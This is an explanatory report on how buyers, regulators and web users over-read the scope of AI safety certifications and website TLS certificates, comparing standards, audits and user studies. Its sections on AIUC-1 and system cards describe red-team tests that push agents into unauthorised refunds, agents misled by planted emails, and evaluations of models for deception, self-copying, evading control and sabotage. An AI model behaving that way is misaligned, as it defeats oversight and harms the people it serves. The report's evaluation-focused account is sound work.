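# How relying parties misread the scope of AI safety certifications

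## What a certificate says, and who relies on it

In an AI safety certificate, an organisation states that it examined an AI system, or the company behind it, and found that it met written criteria. Audit reports and safety seals serve much the same purpose. The customers, regulators and members of the public who read such a document took no part in the examination and usually cannot repeat it. They have to work out from the document what the examination covered, and they can easily assume that it covered more than it did. There is still little evidence on how people read AI certificates. There is far more on website certificates, which let browsers open secure connections and have been in use since the mid-1990s.

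In November 2018 Krebs on Security (2018), a news site on computer crime, showed a live phishing page that imitated PayPal to steal passwords and had a green padlock beside its address. Another page copied the login of Bibox, a cryptocurrency exchange, at an address in which the Vietnamese letter "ỉ" replaced the "i". Chrome showed a red warning when a user opened the Bibox copy, but such warnings come from lists of known phishing sites, not from faults in certificates. Firefox displayed the page normally.

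Phishers can register a domain name of their own and obtain a valid certificate for it, so they have no need to forge one. PhishLabs, an anti-phishing company, found the padlock on 49 percent of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25 percent a year earlier, and most people in its survey thought the green lock meant that a site was legitimate or safe. The method still works. eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) reports that the security firm Clandestine found a batch of look-alike addresses in August 2026, with certificates issued on 10 August by Let's Encrypt, Google Trust Services and Amazon, all legitimate issuers.

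### Attestation, scope and over-reading

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain a settled vocabulary for checking and certifying things. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an attestation as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that a thing demonstrably fulfils "specified requirements". In other words, an identified party states that someone checked a particular thing and found that it met particular criteria. The subject is the thing, person or organisation that the certificate names. The certifier is the body that issues the certificate, which on the web is a certificate authority (CA). ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for attestation by a third party that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. When a company attests to its own product, this is called a "declaration". Few buyers will have seen the standard's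 warning that the assurance in such a statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

A relying party is a person, organisation or program that acts on a certificate without having done the check itself. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate authorities and browser makers have agreed for website certificates, define the term more narrowly. They include only people and legal entities, and exclude a browser maker whose software "merely displays" certificate information. The wider definition is more useful here because, on the web, the program and the person rely on the same certificate for different things.

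How much a relying party may conclude from a certificate depends on its scope. ISO/IEC define scope as the range or characteristics of the objects that the attestation covers. This covers what the certifier examined and in what respect. To judge how far to rely on the certificate, a reader also needs to know the criteria, the thoroughness of the check, its date, and the uses for which the result holds. These six parts are set out below, with the simplest website certificate as the example.

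| Part of scope | What it specifies | In the simplest website certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The thing under examination | One or more domain names, tied to a cryptographic key |
| Property | The feature of that thing which the certifier checked | The applicant's control of those names |
| Criteria | The rules that separate a pass from a fail | One of the methods that the CA/Browser Forum permits |
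| Depth | How much the certifier looked at, and how hard | Often a single automated test for each name |
| Version and date | Which version, checked when, and good until when | The listed names and key, for at most 200 days |
| Conditions of use | The purposes and settings for which the result holds | Authenticating a web server to a browser |

Over-reading means treating a certificate as assurance about something outside its scope. It can happen at any of the six parts, or at several at once. A visitor to the false Bibox page who felt reassured by the padlock misread both the object and the property. The certificate covered a different name from the one the visitor thought was in the address bar, and control of a name is no evidence of honesty.

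Over-reading also differs from relying on a false certificate. The certificate for the look-alike address was true. If a CA had instead issued a thief a certificate for PayPal's real domain, that certificate would have been false, and reading it carefully would not have helped.

### How the browser checks a certificate

To get a certificate, a website's operator generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret, and sends the public one to a certificate authority (CA). The CA must then confirm that the applicant controls the domain name. In one common method, it gives the applicant a long random value to add to the domain's entry in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names. The value must contain at least 112 bits of randomness, which rules out guessing. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require the CA to look up the value from more than one point on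 the network, so that an attacker who has tampered with one route cannot easily fool it. If the value is there, the applicant can evidently change the domain's records. The test establishes only this control, and the CA does not examine the site's content as part of it. Under the rules, CAs also use their own criteria to flag high-risk requests, such as names that phishers might favour, for closer scrutiny.

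The CA then writes the domain name and the public key into a certificate and signs it with its own private key. Anyone who has the CA's public key can verify the signature, which becomes invalid if even one character of the certificate changes.

When a visitor opens the site, the server sends the certificate to the browser. The server also has to prove that it holds the matching private key, since the certificate is public and anyone could copy it. The browser then runs a series of checks.

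1. It follows the signatures. A CA seldom signs a website's certificate with its most important key. It uses an intermediate certificate, which a higher certificate has signed in turn, and the chain has to end at a root certificate that the browser already holds.
2. It compares the host name in the address bar with the names in the certificate. A certificate for one domain is no good for another, however similar the two look to a human eye.
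3. It confirms that the certificate permits this use. A certificate for signing software or encrypting email will not do for a website.
4. It compares today's date with the start and expiry dates.
5. It looks for revocation, meaning that the CA has cancelled the certificate early, perhaps because someone stole the private key. CAs publish signed lists of revoked certificates, and some also run a service that answers queries about a single one.

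Revocation is the weakest of these checks, because a browser can act only on a revocation list or status response it has received. Expiry doesn't depend on the browser receiving anything, and the industry has been shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026, and under the CA/Browser Forum's schedule it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A CA may currently reuse a domain check for up to 200 days before it issues a certificate that lasts another 200, so the check can be nearly 400 days old by the time the certificate expires. By 2029 that maximum age will fall to 57 days.

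The first check depends on the browser's trust store (also called a root store), the collection of root certificates that it accepts without further proof. Only the CA that owns a root certificate signs it, so the certificate's authority comes entirely from the browser or operating-system maker that put it in the store. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires each root to bring Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it, which Google judges at its sole discretion. The policy also restricts Chrome's store to one purpose, authenticating web servers.

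The makers trust different sets of root certificates. Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2022), in *Certificate Root Stores*, counted 432 in Microsoft's store, 159 in Apple's and 158 in Mozilla's, with only 123 common to all three. These differences had little effect on which websites people could reach. Nearly all of the roughly 585,000 trusted certificates in their data led back to a root in all three stores, presumably because a few large CAs issue most certificates. The paper's more serious point is that any CA in the store could in theory vouch for a false copy of any website, including sites that never dealt with it. Users therefore depend on dozens of companies, most of which they have neither chosen nor heard of, and on the browser maker to remove the bad ones.

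### What the three levels of validation check

Before issuing any website certificate, a certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the domain. If that is the only check, the certificate is domain-validated (DV), and according to MozillaWiki, the CA makes no claims about who operates the site.

For organisation validation (OV), the CA also verifies the organisation's name and address that will appear in the certificate. It can consult a government agency, use a reliable commercial database, visit the premises, or accept a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. A utility bill is enough to confirm the address, but not the organisation's identity.

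Extended validation (EV) checks legal identity more thoroughly. Its aim, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), is "reasonable assurance" that a specific legal entity controls the site. The certificate lists that entity's name, place of business, jurisdiction of incorporation or registration, and registration number or something similar. The extra checks do not strengthen the encryption.

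The Forum is unusually frank about the limits of EV. Its guidelines say that these certificates concern the subject's identity, not its behaviour, and give no assurance that the subject is actively doing business, complies with the law, is honest and reputable, or is "safe" to do business with. Yet a page earlier, the same guidelines give EV the secondary purpose of helping to "establish the legitimacy of a business" and of making phishing harder. *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, by Felt, Reeder and colleagues, notes that EV's designers first envisioned it as a strong defence against phishing. The stated purposes and the exclusions can both be true, since a verified company name does make some frauds more difficult and gives the police somewhere to start. Still, a reader who sees only the purposes could reasonably conclude that a certificate vouches for a business's conduct, which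 the exclusions rule out.

### Two readers of the same certificate

The browser tests a certificate against a short list of conditions, then either accepts it or interrupts the visit with a warning. It does not assess whether the company behind the site is trustworthy. Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, write that with a valid certificate the connection is private and tamper-free, but the website at the other end could still be malicious or compromised. The visitor sees only a small symbol, or none, and any conclusion that the site is genuine or its owner honest is the visitor's own. Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a more neutral icon because so many people misunderstood it.

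A different signal can sometimes support part of the broad claim. United States government websites carry a banner that lists two signals separately: an address ending in .gov belongs to an official government organisation, and the lock means that the visitor has safely connected to the site. The assurance about who runs the site comes from the restriction on who may use .gov, not from the lock.

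This division of labour protects even people who have never heard of a certificate authority, because their software enforces the certificate's narrow claim at every visit. The mechanism works for that claim, but people can still be harmed when they read more into the certificate.

A buyer usually receives an AI certificate as a PDF, or sees a seal on the supplier's website, and has no software that checks whether the model now answering its requests is the version the certifier examined, whether the certificate has expired, or whether the buyer's use meets the stated conditions. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace it without the customer noticing. A customer who downloads the model could compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with one in the certificate, if the certifier had published one, but a match would show only that the file is the one the certificate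 refers to. A management-system certificate, such as one to the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't allow even this comparison, because the certifier examined an organisation's processes and did not certify any model. The relying party therefore has to check even the certificate's narrow claim by hand, starting with what it covers.

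## What current AI certificates cover

The certificates and reports available in late 2026 differ first in what the certifier examined. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management processes, AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent, and UL 3115 covers a manufactured product. The law adds two more, the CE marking of high-risk AI systems in the European Union and the bias audit of hiring software in New York City. Buyers also rely on the outside tests that AI developers report when they release a model, although nobody issues a certificate for those.

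### ISO/IEC 42001: an organisation's processes

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews that managers use to control the work. The certificate states that the organisation operates such a system. Organisations that only use AI can also apply, so a certified company may never have built a model.

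The main text of the standard sets requirements that every applicant must meet. An annex adds 38 controls, such as keeping event logs, checking data quality and assessing how a system might affect people. The organisation chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it left the others out. The standard does not set an acceptable error rate or a required level of resistance to attack. Each organisation decides which risks it will accept and must keep to that decision, so two certified companies may accept very different risks.

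The organisation also drafts the scope statement, which names the activities, sites and AI systems that the management system covers. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, by the audit firm Sensiba, advises clients to consider the internal and external factors that affect their AI, then the people with an interest in it, and to check the result against their own AI policies before writing the statement. *ISO 42001 Scope*, a guide from the compliance firm CertPro, says auditors will question a scope that leaves out significant AI systems without a credible reason. It also warns that a badly drawn scope can produce a certificate that misses the organisation's most significant AI risks.

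Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot and a tool that ranks job applicants, and has only the chatbot team certified. The certificate is accurate, but it gives no assurance to an employer who buys the ranking tool. The employer will find this out only by reading the scope statement, because the badge on the company's website looks the same whichever team is certified.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the audit into two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, review the proposed scope and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the system. For example, an auditor might open the risk assessment for one model and confirm that the right manager approved it, but neither stage requires the auditor to run the model. The organisation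 must correct any major failing before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal.

The auditors need some knowledge of AI to do even this well. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) addresses this by adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for any body that certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It covers matters such as competence, consistency and impartiality. Accreditation bodies then check the certifiers. BSI, the British standards and certification company, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies. However, accreditation is voluntary in most places, and an unaccredited firm can sell a certificate with the same standard number. A buyer has to look for the accreditation body's mark or ask whether the certifier is accredited.

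### AIUC-1: a particular AI agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. Each certificate covers one product or system. It lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified. KPMG, which also has a certified agent, lists Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders and describes them as organisations with certified "AI-native operations". That wording stretches the certificate's scope from an agent to the business around it.

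AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators. The submission reproduces the standard's 15 July 2026 release, which contains 51 active requirements in six domains. Six of these requirements, spread across three domains, call for tests by outside experts at least every three months.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples | Quarterly outside tests |
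|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another; prevent leaks of personal data | None specified |
| Security | 10 | Detect hostile inputs; limit what the agent can reach | Resistance to attack |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful or off-topic outputs | Harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, and risks the customer defines |
| Reliability | 4 | Reduce fabricated answers; restrict the use of tools | Fabricated answers and tool use |
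| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; log activity; vet suppliers | None specified |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | None specified |

AIUC illustrates the method with an agent that can issue refunds. The company running the agent first provides evidence of its controls, including settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, transaction caps, and logs of the agent's actions. A tester then tries to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't, open restricted data, or make a decision outside its authority. The report records the pass criteria, the failures, and the results of a retest after fixes. This evaluation addresses most buyers' question far more directly than an audit of management processes does, because the tester has tried to make the system fail.

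The requirements vary greatly in depth. Much of the accountability domain consists of documents, such as a written plan for who does what after a harmful output. In the society domain, the main evidence for both requirements is test results from the underlying model's developer on the model's ability to assist with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Blocking requests for such help in the agent itself is only a control that a company "may" add. A buyer who sees "society" on the list of domains could easily assume that AIUC or the auditor had tested for these dangers, when the certificate may rest on what the model's developer reported.

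AIUC-1's optional requirements include flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to pause or redirect the agent. Human approval before the agent uses a sensitive tool is a supplementary control. Two agents can therefore both hold AIUC-1 certificates when only one lets users pause it, so a buyer needs the list of requirements that applied to the agent they are considering.

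Several parties produce the result. Under the current arrangement, external auditors whom AIUC accredits assess the controls, AIUC runs the technical tests, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. Schellman (2026), a compliance auditor, became the first of these auditors in February. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes a process of four to eight weeks:

1. After the parties agree which agents to assess, AIUC's team compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard.
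2. The same team works with the company to fill the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent against hostile scenarios, looking for fabricated answers, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and the like.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms.

AIUC thus helps the applicant prepare for an examination that AIUC partly conducts. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certifiers of management systems from consulting on them, to avoid this conflict of interest. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, raises a broader concern in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible, so it profits from more certificates at every step. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC loses money when a certified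 agent causes a claim. This reply has some force for harms that the policies cover and that appear quickly. It is weaker for harms that are rare or slow to appear, and for harms to people who are not policyholders and never make a claim.

Certification partners also make their own claims about what a certificate shows. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the AIUC-1 certificate as a way to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". According to the same page, BSI itself audits the operational controls, which cover governance, policies and processes. The page also cites BSI's three accreditations as a reason to choose the company for AIUC-1, but all three are for ISO/IEC 42001 and none covers AIUC-1.

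An agent can change much faster than a company's policies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, describes AIUC-1 certification as quarterly attack tests plus a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. Under the standard, the company should define which changes between tests need formal approval, such as a new underlying model or a 10 percent shift in test performance. The company's own designated manager gives that approval. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

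In its filing, AIUC recommends that banks reassess a deployed system after a much longer list of changes, including new instructions to the model, new tools, wider permissions, new data sources and a different group of customers. Most vendors of AI agents probably make at least one such change within a year, so the date on a certificate doesn't guarantee that the agent has stayed the same since then.

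Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides which of its products counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. A certificate for "the agent" that gives no model version or list of tools may not cover the configuration a customer uses. AIUC concedes that a supplier's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled in the buyer's environment, and that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. These admissions are more credible because AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but a buyer who sees only the badge will not come across them.

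### SOC 2 and its pairing with AIUC-1

American software buyers have long asked suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes the system it wants examined. Security is always included, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a past period, usually some months.

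SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate, although suppliers often display it as one. Even if the accountant gives a qualified opinion, meaning that some controls fell short, the supplier can truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report. The accountant's conclusion may also depend on customers doing certain things themselves, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. It doesn't fully apply to a customer who doesn't do them.

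In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which they describe as the first "comprehensive, independent review of business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), calls it a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The pairing makes sense because an agent that passes every attack test is still dangerous if too many employees can log in to the server it runs on. SOC 2 addresses that kind of weakness, but its criteria were not designed for an agent that an attacker misleads through a planted email.

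However, "comprehensive" overstates what a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate cover together. The system that the supplier describes for its SOC 2 report may not have the same boundary as the agent that AIUC tested. For example, a supplier could have a SOC 2 report on its main cloud service and an AIUC-1 certificate on an agent that runs partly somewhere else. A buyer should compare the two boundaries before combining the results.

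The SOC 2 criteria, which accountants use to assess controls over organisations' information systems, may also change (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA is taking comments on proposed changes until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If it adopts the changes, reports under the old and new criteria will probably both circulate as SOC 2 reports for a while.

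### UL 3115: a product with AI inside

UL Solutions, the American testing company whose mark appears on electrical goods, uses UL 3115 to certify products that contain AI. The certificate covers the product as the manufacturer sells it. A certificate for a home robot, for example, does not cover the same AI model in another company's car.

AI CERTs, a training company, reports that the certificate lasts three years and that UL makes annual surveillance visits. Changes to the product can lead to suspension without notice. The manufacturer may use the mark only for the covered products and has to remove it if UL withdraws the certificate. On paper, these terms tie the certificate to a version more firmly than AIUC-1 does, at least if UL learns of the changes. Unlike a kettle, which seldom changes after it leaves the factory, a product with AI in it may receive new software every month, and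 an annual visit can catch only some of those changes.

Shoppers may also read too much into the letters UL, which they may know from plugs and appliances. On those products, the mark concerns hazards such as fire and electric shock. A product could carry a UL mark for its wiring and have no UL 3115 certificate for its AI.

### CE marking under the EU AI Act

The CE marking on a product is the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets the European Union laws that require the marking. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this to high-risk AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts, and systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, border control and law enforcement. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act, which do not involve a CE marking.

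A provider that affixes the marking attests that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements call for measures appropriate to the system's purpose. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but lets the provider set the figure, which the provider must state in the instructions for use.

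For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment alone. Its staff check that its quality management system meets the Act, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. No outsider has to examine the system before it goes on the market. In ISO/IEC terms this is a declaration, so calling such a system "CE certified" is wrong.

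There are two main exceptions. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. AI in a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do, goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. When a notified body takes part, its identification number follows the letters "CE". Few people know what this small number means, but it lets a reader tell an outside check from a self-assessment.

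A provider can also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion, and the system then needs no CE marking under the Act. A missing CE marking therefore doesn't show that the provider has broken the law.

The declaration covers the system's intended purpose, as the provider defines it. If the provider intended a tool for sorting job applications, its assessment is not valid for choosing whom to dismiss. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the provider planned and documented in advance, such as continued learning within set limits, do not count as substantial. Notified bodies issue renewable certificates that last up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products.

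These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until then, a CE marking on a product containing AI will normally refer to other laws, such as those on electrical safety or medical devices. A buyer who takes it as a sign of compliance with the AI Act's high-risk rules is assuming a check that is not yet legally required.

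### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

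The city's rules specify the arithmetic. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number of applicants in that group, which gives the selection rate. The auditor then computes

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool passes 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, and may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

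Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. "Independently audited for bias" therefore means only that someone calculated the ratios, whether or not they were good. The calculation leaves out age and disability, and does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The data may come from other employers that use the same tool, or from a test set if there is too little historical data, so the ratios may not describe the employer's own applicants.

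Because the audit is so narrow, anyone who reads the published table can see exactly what the auditor measured, which most AI certificates don't show. But few employers publish such a table. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that candidates are supposed to get. Each employer decides whether its software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers. The researchers called this "null compliance".

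The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement suggests that a fair part of the gap is real. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Outside tests in developers' system cards

When a leading AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Many of these cards report tests by outside organisations. The developer chooses whom to invite, when to give them access and, within limits, what to publish. No standard governs the tests, and the evaluators don't certify the model or say that it has passed. Even so, a buyer who hears "tested by independent experts before release" in a sales presentation can treat the claim much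 like a certificate.

The version tested is a particular difficulty, because outside evaluators often work on a model that the developer is still training. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had examined an early version and advised against releasing it. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. Apollo's result was therefore about a version that customers never received, and the same would have been true of a reassuring result.

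Evaluators also answer narrower questions than readers tend to assume. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and evading control, or by sabotaging its developer. METR said this conclusion rested partly on information from OpenAI that it could not check. The assessment did not address whether GPT-5 might help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a company could trust it with customers' records. A good evaluator's report often discloses its limits more clearly than any certificate, but a developer who reduces the report to a paragraph can easily leave them out.

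### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Object | Property | Criteria | Depth | Version and date | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation, or a named part of it | Management of AI work | The standard, with controls the organisation selects | Two-stage audit of documents, interviews and sampled records | Three years, with yearly audits | Activities in the scope statement |
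| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent or agentic system | Controls, and behaviour under test | The AIUC-1 release used, less optional items not selected | Evidence audit and technical tests | 12 months, with quarterly retests | The configuration the vendor put forward |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's system | Controls over information | AICPA criteria, in categories the company selects | Accountant's examination of the controls | One date, or a past period | The described service, if customers do their part |
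| UL 3115 certificate | A product containing AI | Safety of the AI in the product | UL 3115 | Product evaluation and yearly visits | Three years; changes can lead to suspension | Covered products only |
| CE marking under the AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Conformity with the Act | The Act's requirements | Usually the provider's own assessment | Until a substantial modification; outside certificates expire sooner or later | The intended purpose |
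| Local Law 144 audit | A hiring or promotion tool | Differences in selection or scoring by sex and race or ethnicity | The city's formulas, with no pass mark | A statistical calculation | Within the past year | Hiring and promotion in New York City |
| Outside test in a system card | A model, often before release | The abilities or risks the evaluator tested | The evaluator's own | Varies with time and access | The version tested, on the test dates | The test set-up |

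No current AI certificate covers whether the version of an AI system a buyer is using today will behave safely in the buyer's own setting.

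## What web users made of the padlock and the company name

A symbol in a browser's address bar is useless if people don't notice it, or don't notice when it has gone. It can do harm if they take it to mean that the site is honest, since a fraudster can display it too. Designers can't easily fix both problems at once, because when a bigger padlock gets more people to notice it, more people will also misread it. Early research on browsers dealt mostly with inattention, and that evidence is strong. The evidence on misreading came later and takes more interpretation.

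### Three laboratory studies, 2006 to 2008

Browsers marked a secure connection with a padlock and the letters "https", which stand for the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when both disappear. The researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank, nearly all of them students, and asked them to look up details such as an account balance or the date of the last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts and passwords. The other 39 played a doctor who banked there, and 20 of those 39 also read that the doctor worried about keeping the password safe.

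Everyone first logged in under normal conditions. At the second login, software on the laptop hid the padlock and "https". At the third, it also replaced a picture the customer had chosen, which the bank shows at login as proof that the page is genuine, with a misspelled maintenance notice. At the fourth, it replaced the password page with a full-page warning, copied from Internet Explorer 7, that advised the customer to close the site. The numbers below leave out people whose behaviour the researchers could not confirm.

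| Change at login | Entered the password anyway | Of those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" hidden | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture removed as well | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

No participant withheld a password because the padlock was missing, and none mentioned its absence when asked about difficulties with the task. Ignorance of the HTTPS indicators can't fully explain this, because three participants mentioned them afterwards while explaining how they had reacted to something else. The bank had also taught its customers to look for the picture, which may have drawn their attention away from the padlock. The warning worked much better, but the comparison is imperfect because everyone met the three changes in the same order, so people who reached the warning had already seen the other two.

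Users can also over-read the picture. Recognising it does not prove that the site is valid, because an attacker between the customer and the bank can fetch the picture and pass it on. Yet Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that they were at the valid site. One participant reported ignoring the browser's warning and entering the password after seeing the right picture.

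EV was new at the time, and its supporters hoped that a company name would succeed where the padlock had not. Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for EV sites and showed the owner's name. *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) reports a September 2006 study in which 27 people judged whether 12 web pages were real. The participants first got to know the genuine PayPal and Bank of the West sites. One group saw the green bar there and read parts of the browser's help file about it, another saw the green bar without explanation, and a control group never saw it.

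Some of the fakes had look-alike addresses, such as bankofthevvest.com, with two v's for the w. Others were "picture-in-picture" attacks, in which a web page draws a false browser window, with its own address bar and padlock, inside the real one. Participants accepted the false windows 63 percent of the time. They accepted look-alike addresses 48 percent of the time without a browser warning and 11 percent of the time with a yellow "suspicious" warning. The green bar did not significantly help participants detect either attack. Those who had seen it without explanation did about as well as the control group, and none of them reported using its colour to decide.

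People who read the help file were more likely to accept a genuine PayPal page that looked odd, but also more likely than the control group to fall for the false windows. The help file described the browser's phishing filter as well as EV, and several readers took the description of the filter to mean that every fake would set off a warning. When no warning came, they assumed the page was safe and overlooked the missing green bar.

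The evidence for this result is weak. The study had 27 people in three groups, the difference on false windows only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and nobody can separate the effect of the EV text from that of the filter text. Still, it is plausible that people become less careful when they learn that a check exists but not what it misses.

In *Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, Sobey, Biddle and colleagues (2008) used an eye tracker to record where people looked. Their 28 participants, aged 18 to 29, visited seven invented computer shops that looked much alike, wrote down prices, and rated from 1 to 10 how willing they would be to pay there with their own credit card. Some visits used a test version of Firefox 3, in which a small clickable area beside the address revealed the certificate details. Others used the researchers'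 own design, a white button that showed one green light for no certificate, two for an ordinary certificate and three for an EV certificate.

No participants noticed Firefox's design. Fifteen noticed the green lights, as the eye tracker confirmed, but only three used them to make decisions. Nobody clicked on either design. Some who saw the lights but ignored them said they didn't understand them or had assumed all the sites were the same. Participants who looked at any security symbol spent about 9 percent of their time on the browser's frame, compared with 3.5 percent for the others. Several participants had searched the shop's own pages for reassurance, such as security logos or statements about card payments, which any shop can add.

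Eleven participants did look at the symbols regularly. On average they gave 3.41 to shops without a certificate, 5.50 to shops with an ordinary one, and 5.95 to shops with EV. The rise from no certificate to either kind was significant, but the further rise to EV was not. So these participants gave shops higher ratings for encryption but little or no extra credit for a verified company name, which is odd if they were judging whether to trust the shop. Their reaction was partly sensible, since encryption stops an eavesdropper from stealing a card number. But it doesn't stop a shop from taking the money and sending no goods, and a single rating can't show which of these dangers people had in mind.

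### What people said the padlock meant

In 2015, Felt and colleagues offered volunteers a Chrome add-on that invited them, when they visited a suitable website, to take a short survey about the symbol beside the address. Of the 1,329 respondents, 733 answered a question about the green padlock and 596 answered one about the plain white symbol that Chrome then showed for unencrypted sites.

Most people knew roughly what the padlock was. About 40 percent mentioned the connection, 34 percent HTTPS or a related protocol, 13 percent identity, and 36 percent security in general, with some answers counted in more than one category. Only about 3 percent said explicitly that HTTPS showed the website was trustworthy. The white symbol confused people far more. Just 21 percent said it meant a lack of security, and a few thought it meant the page was secure.

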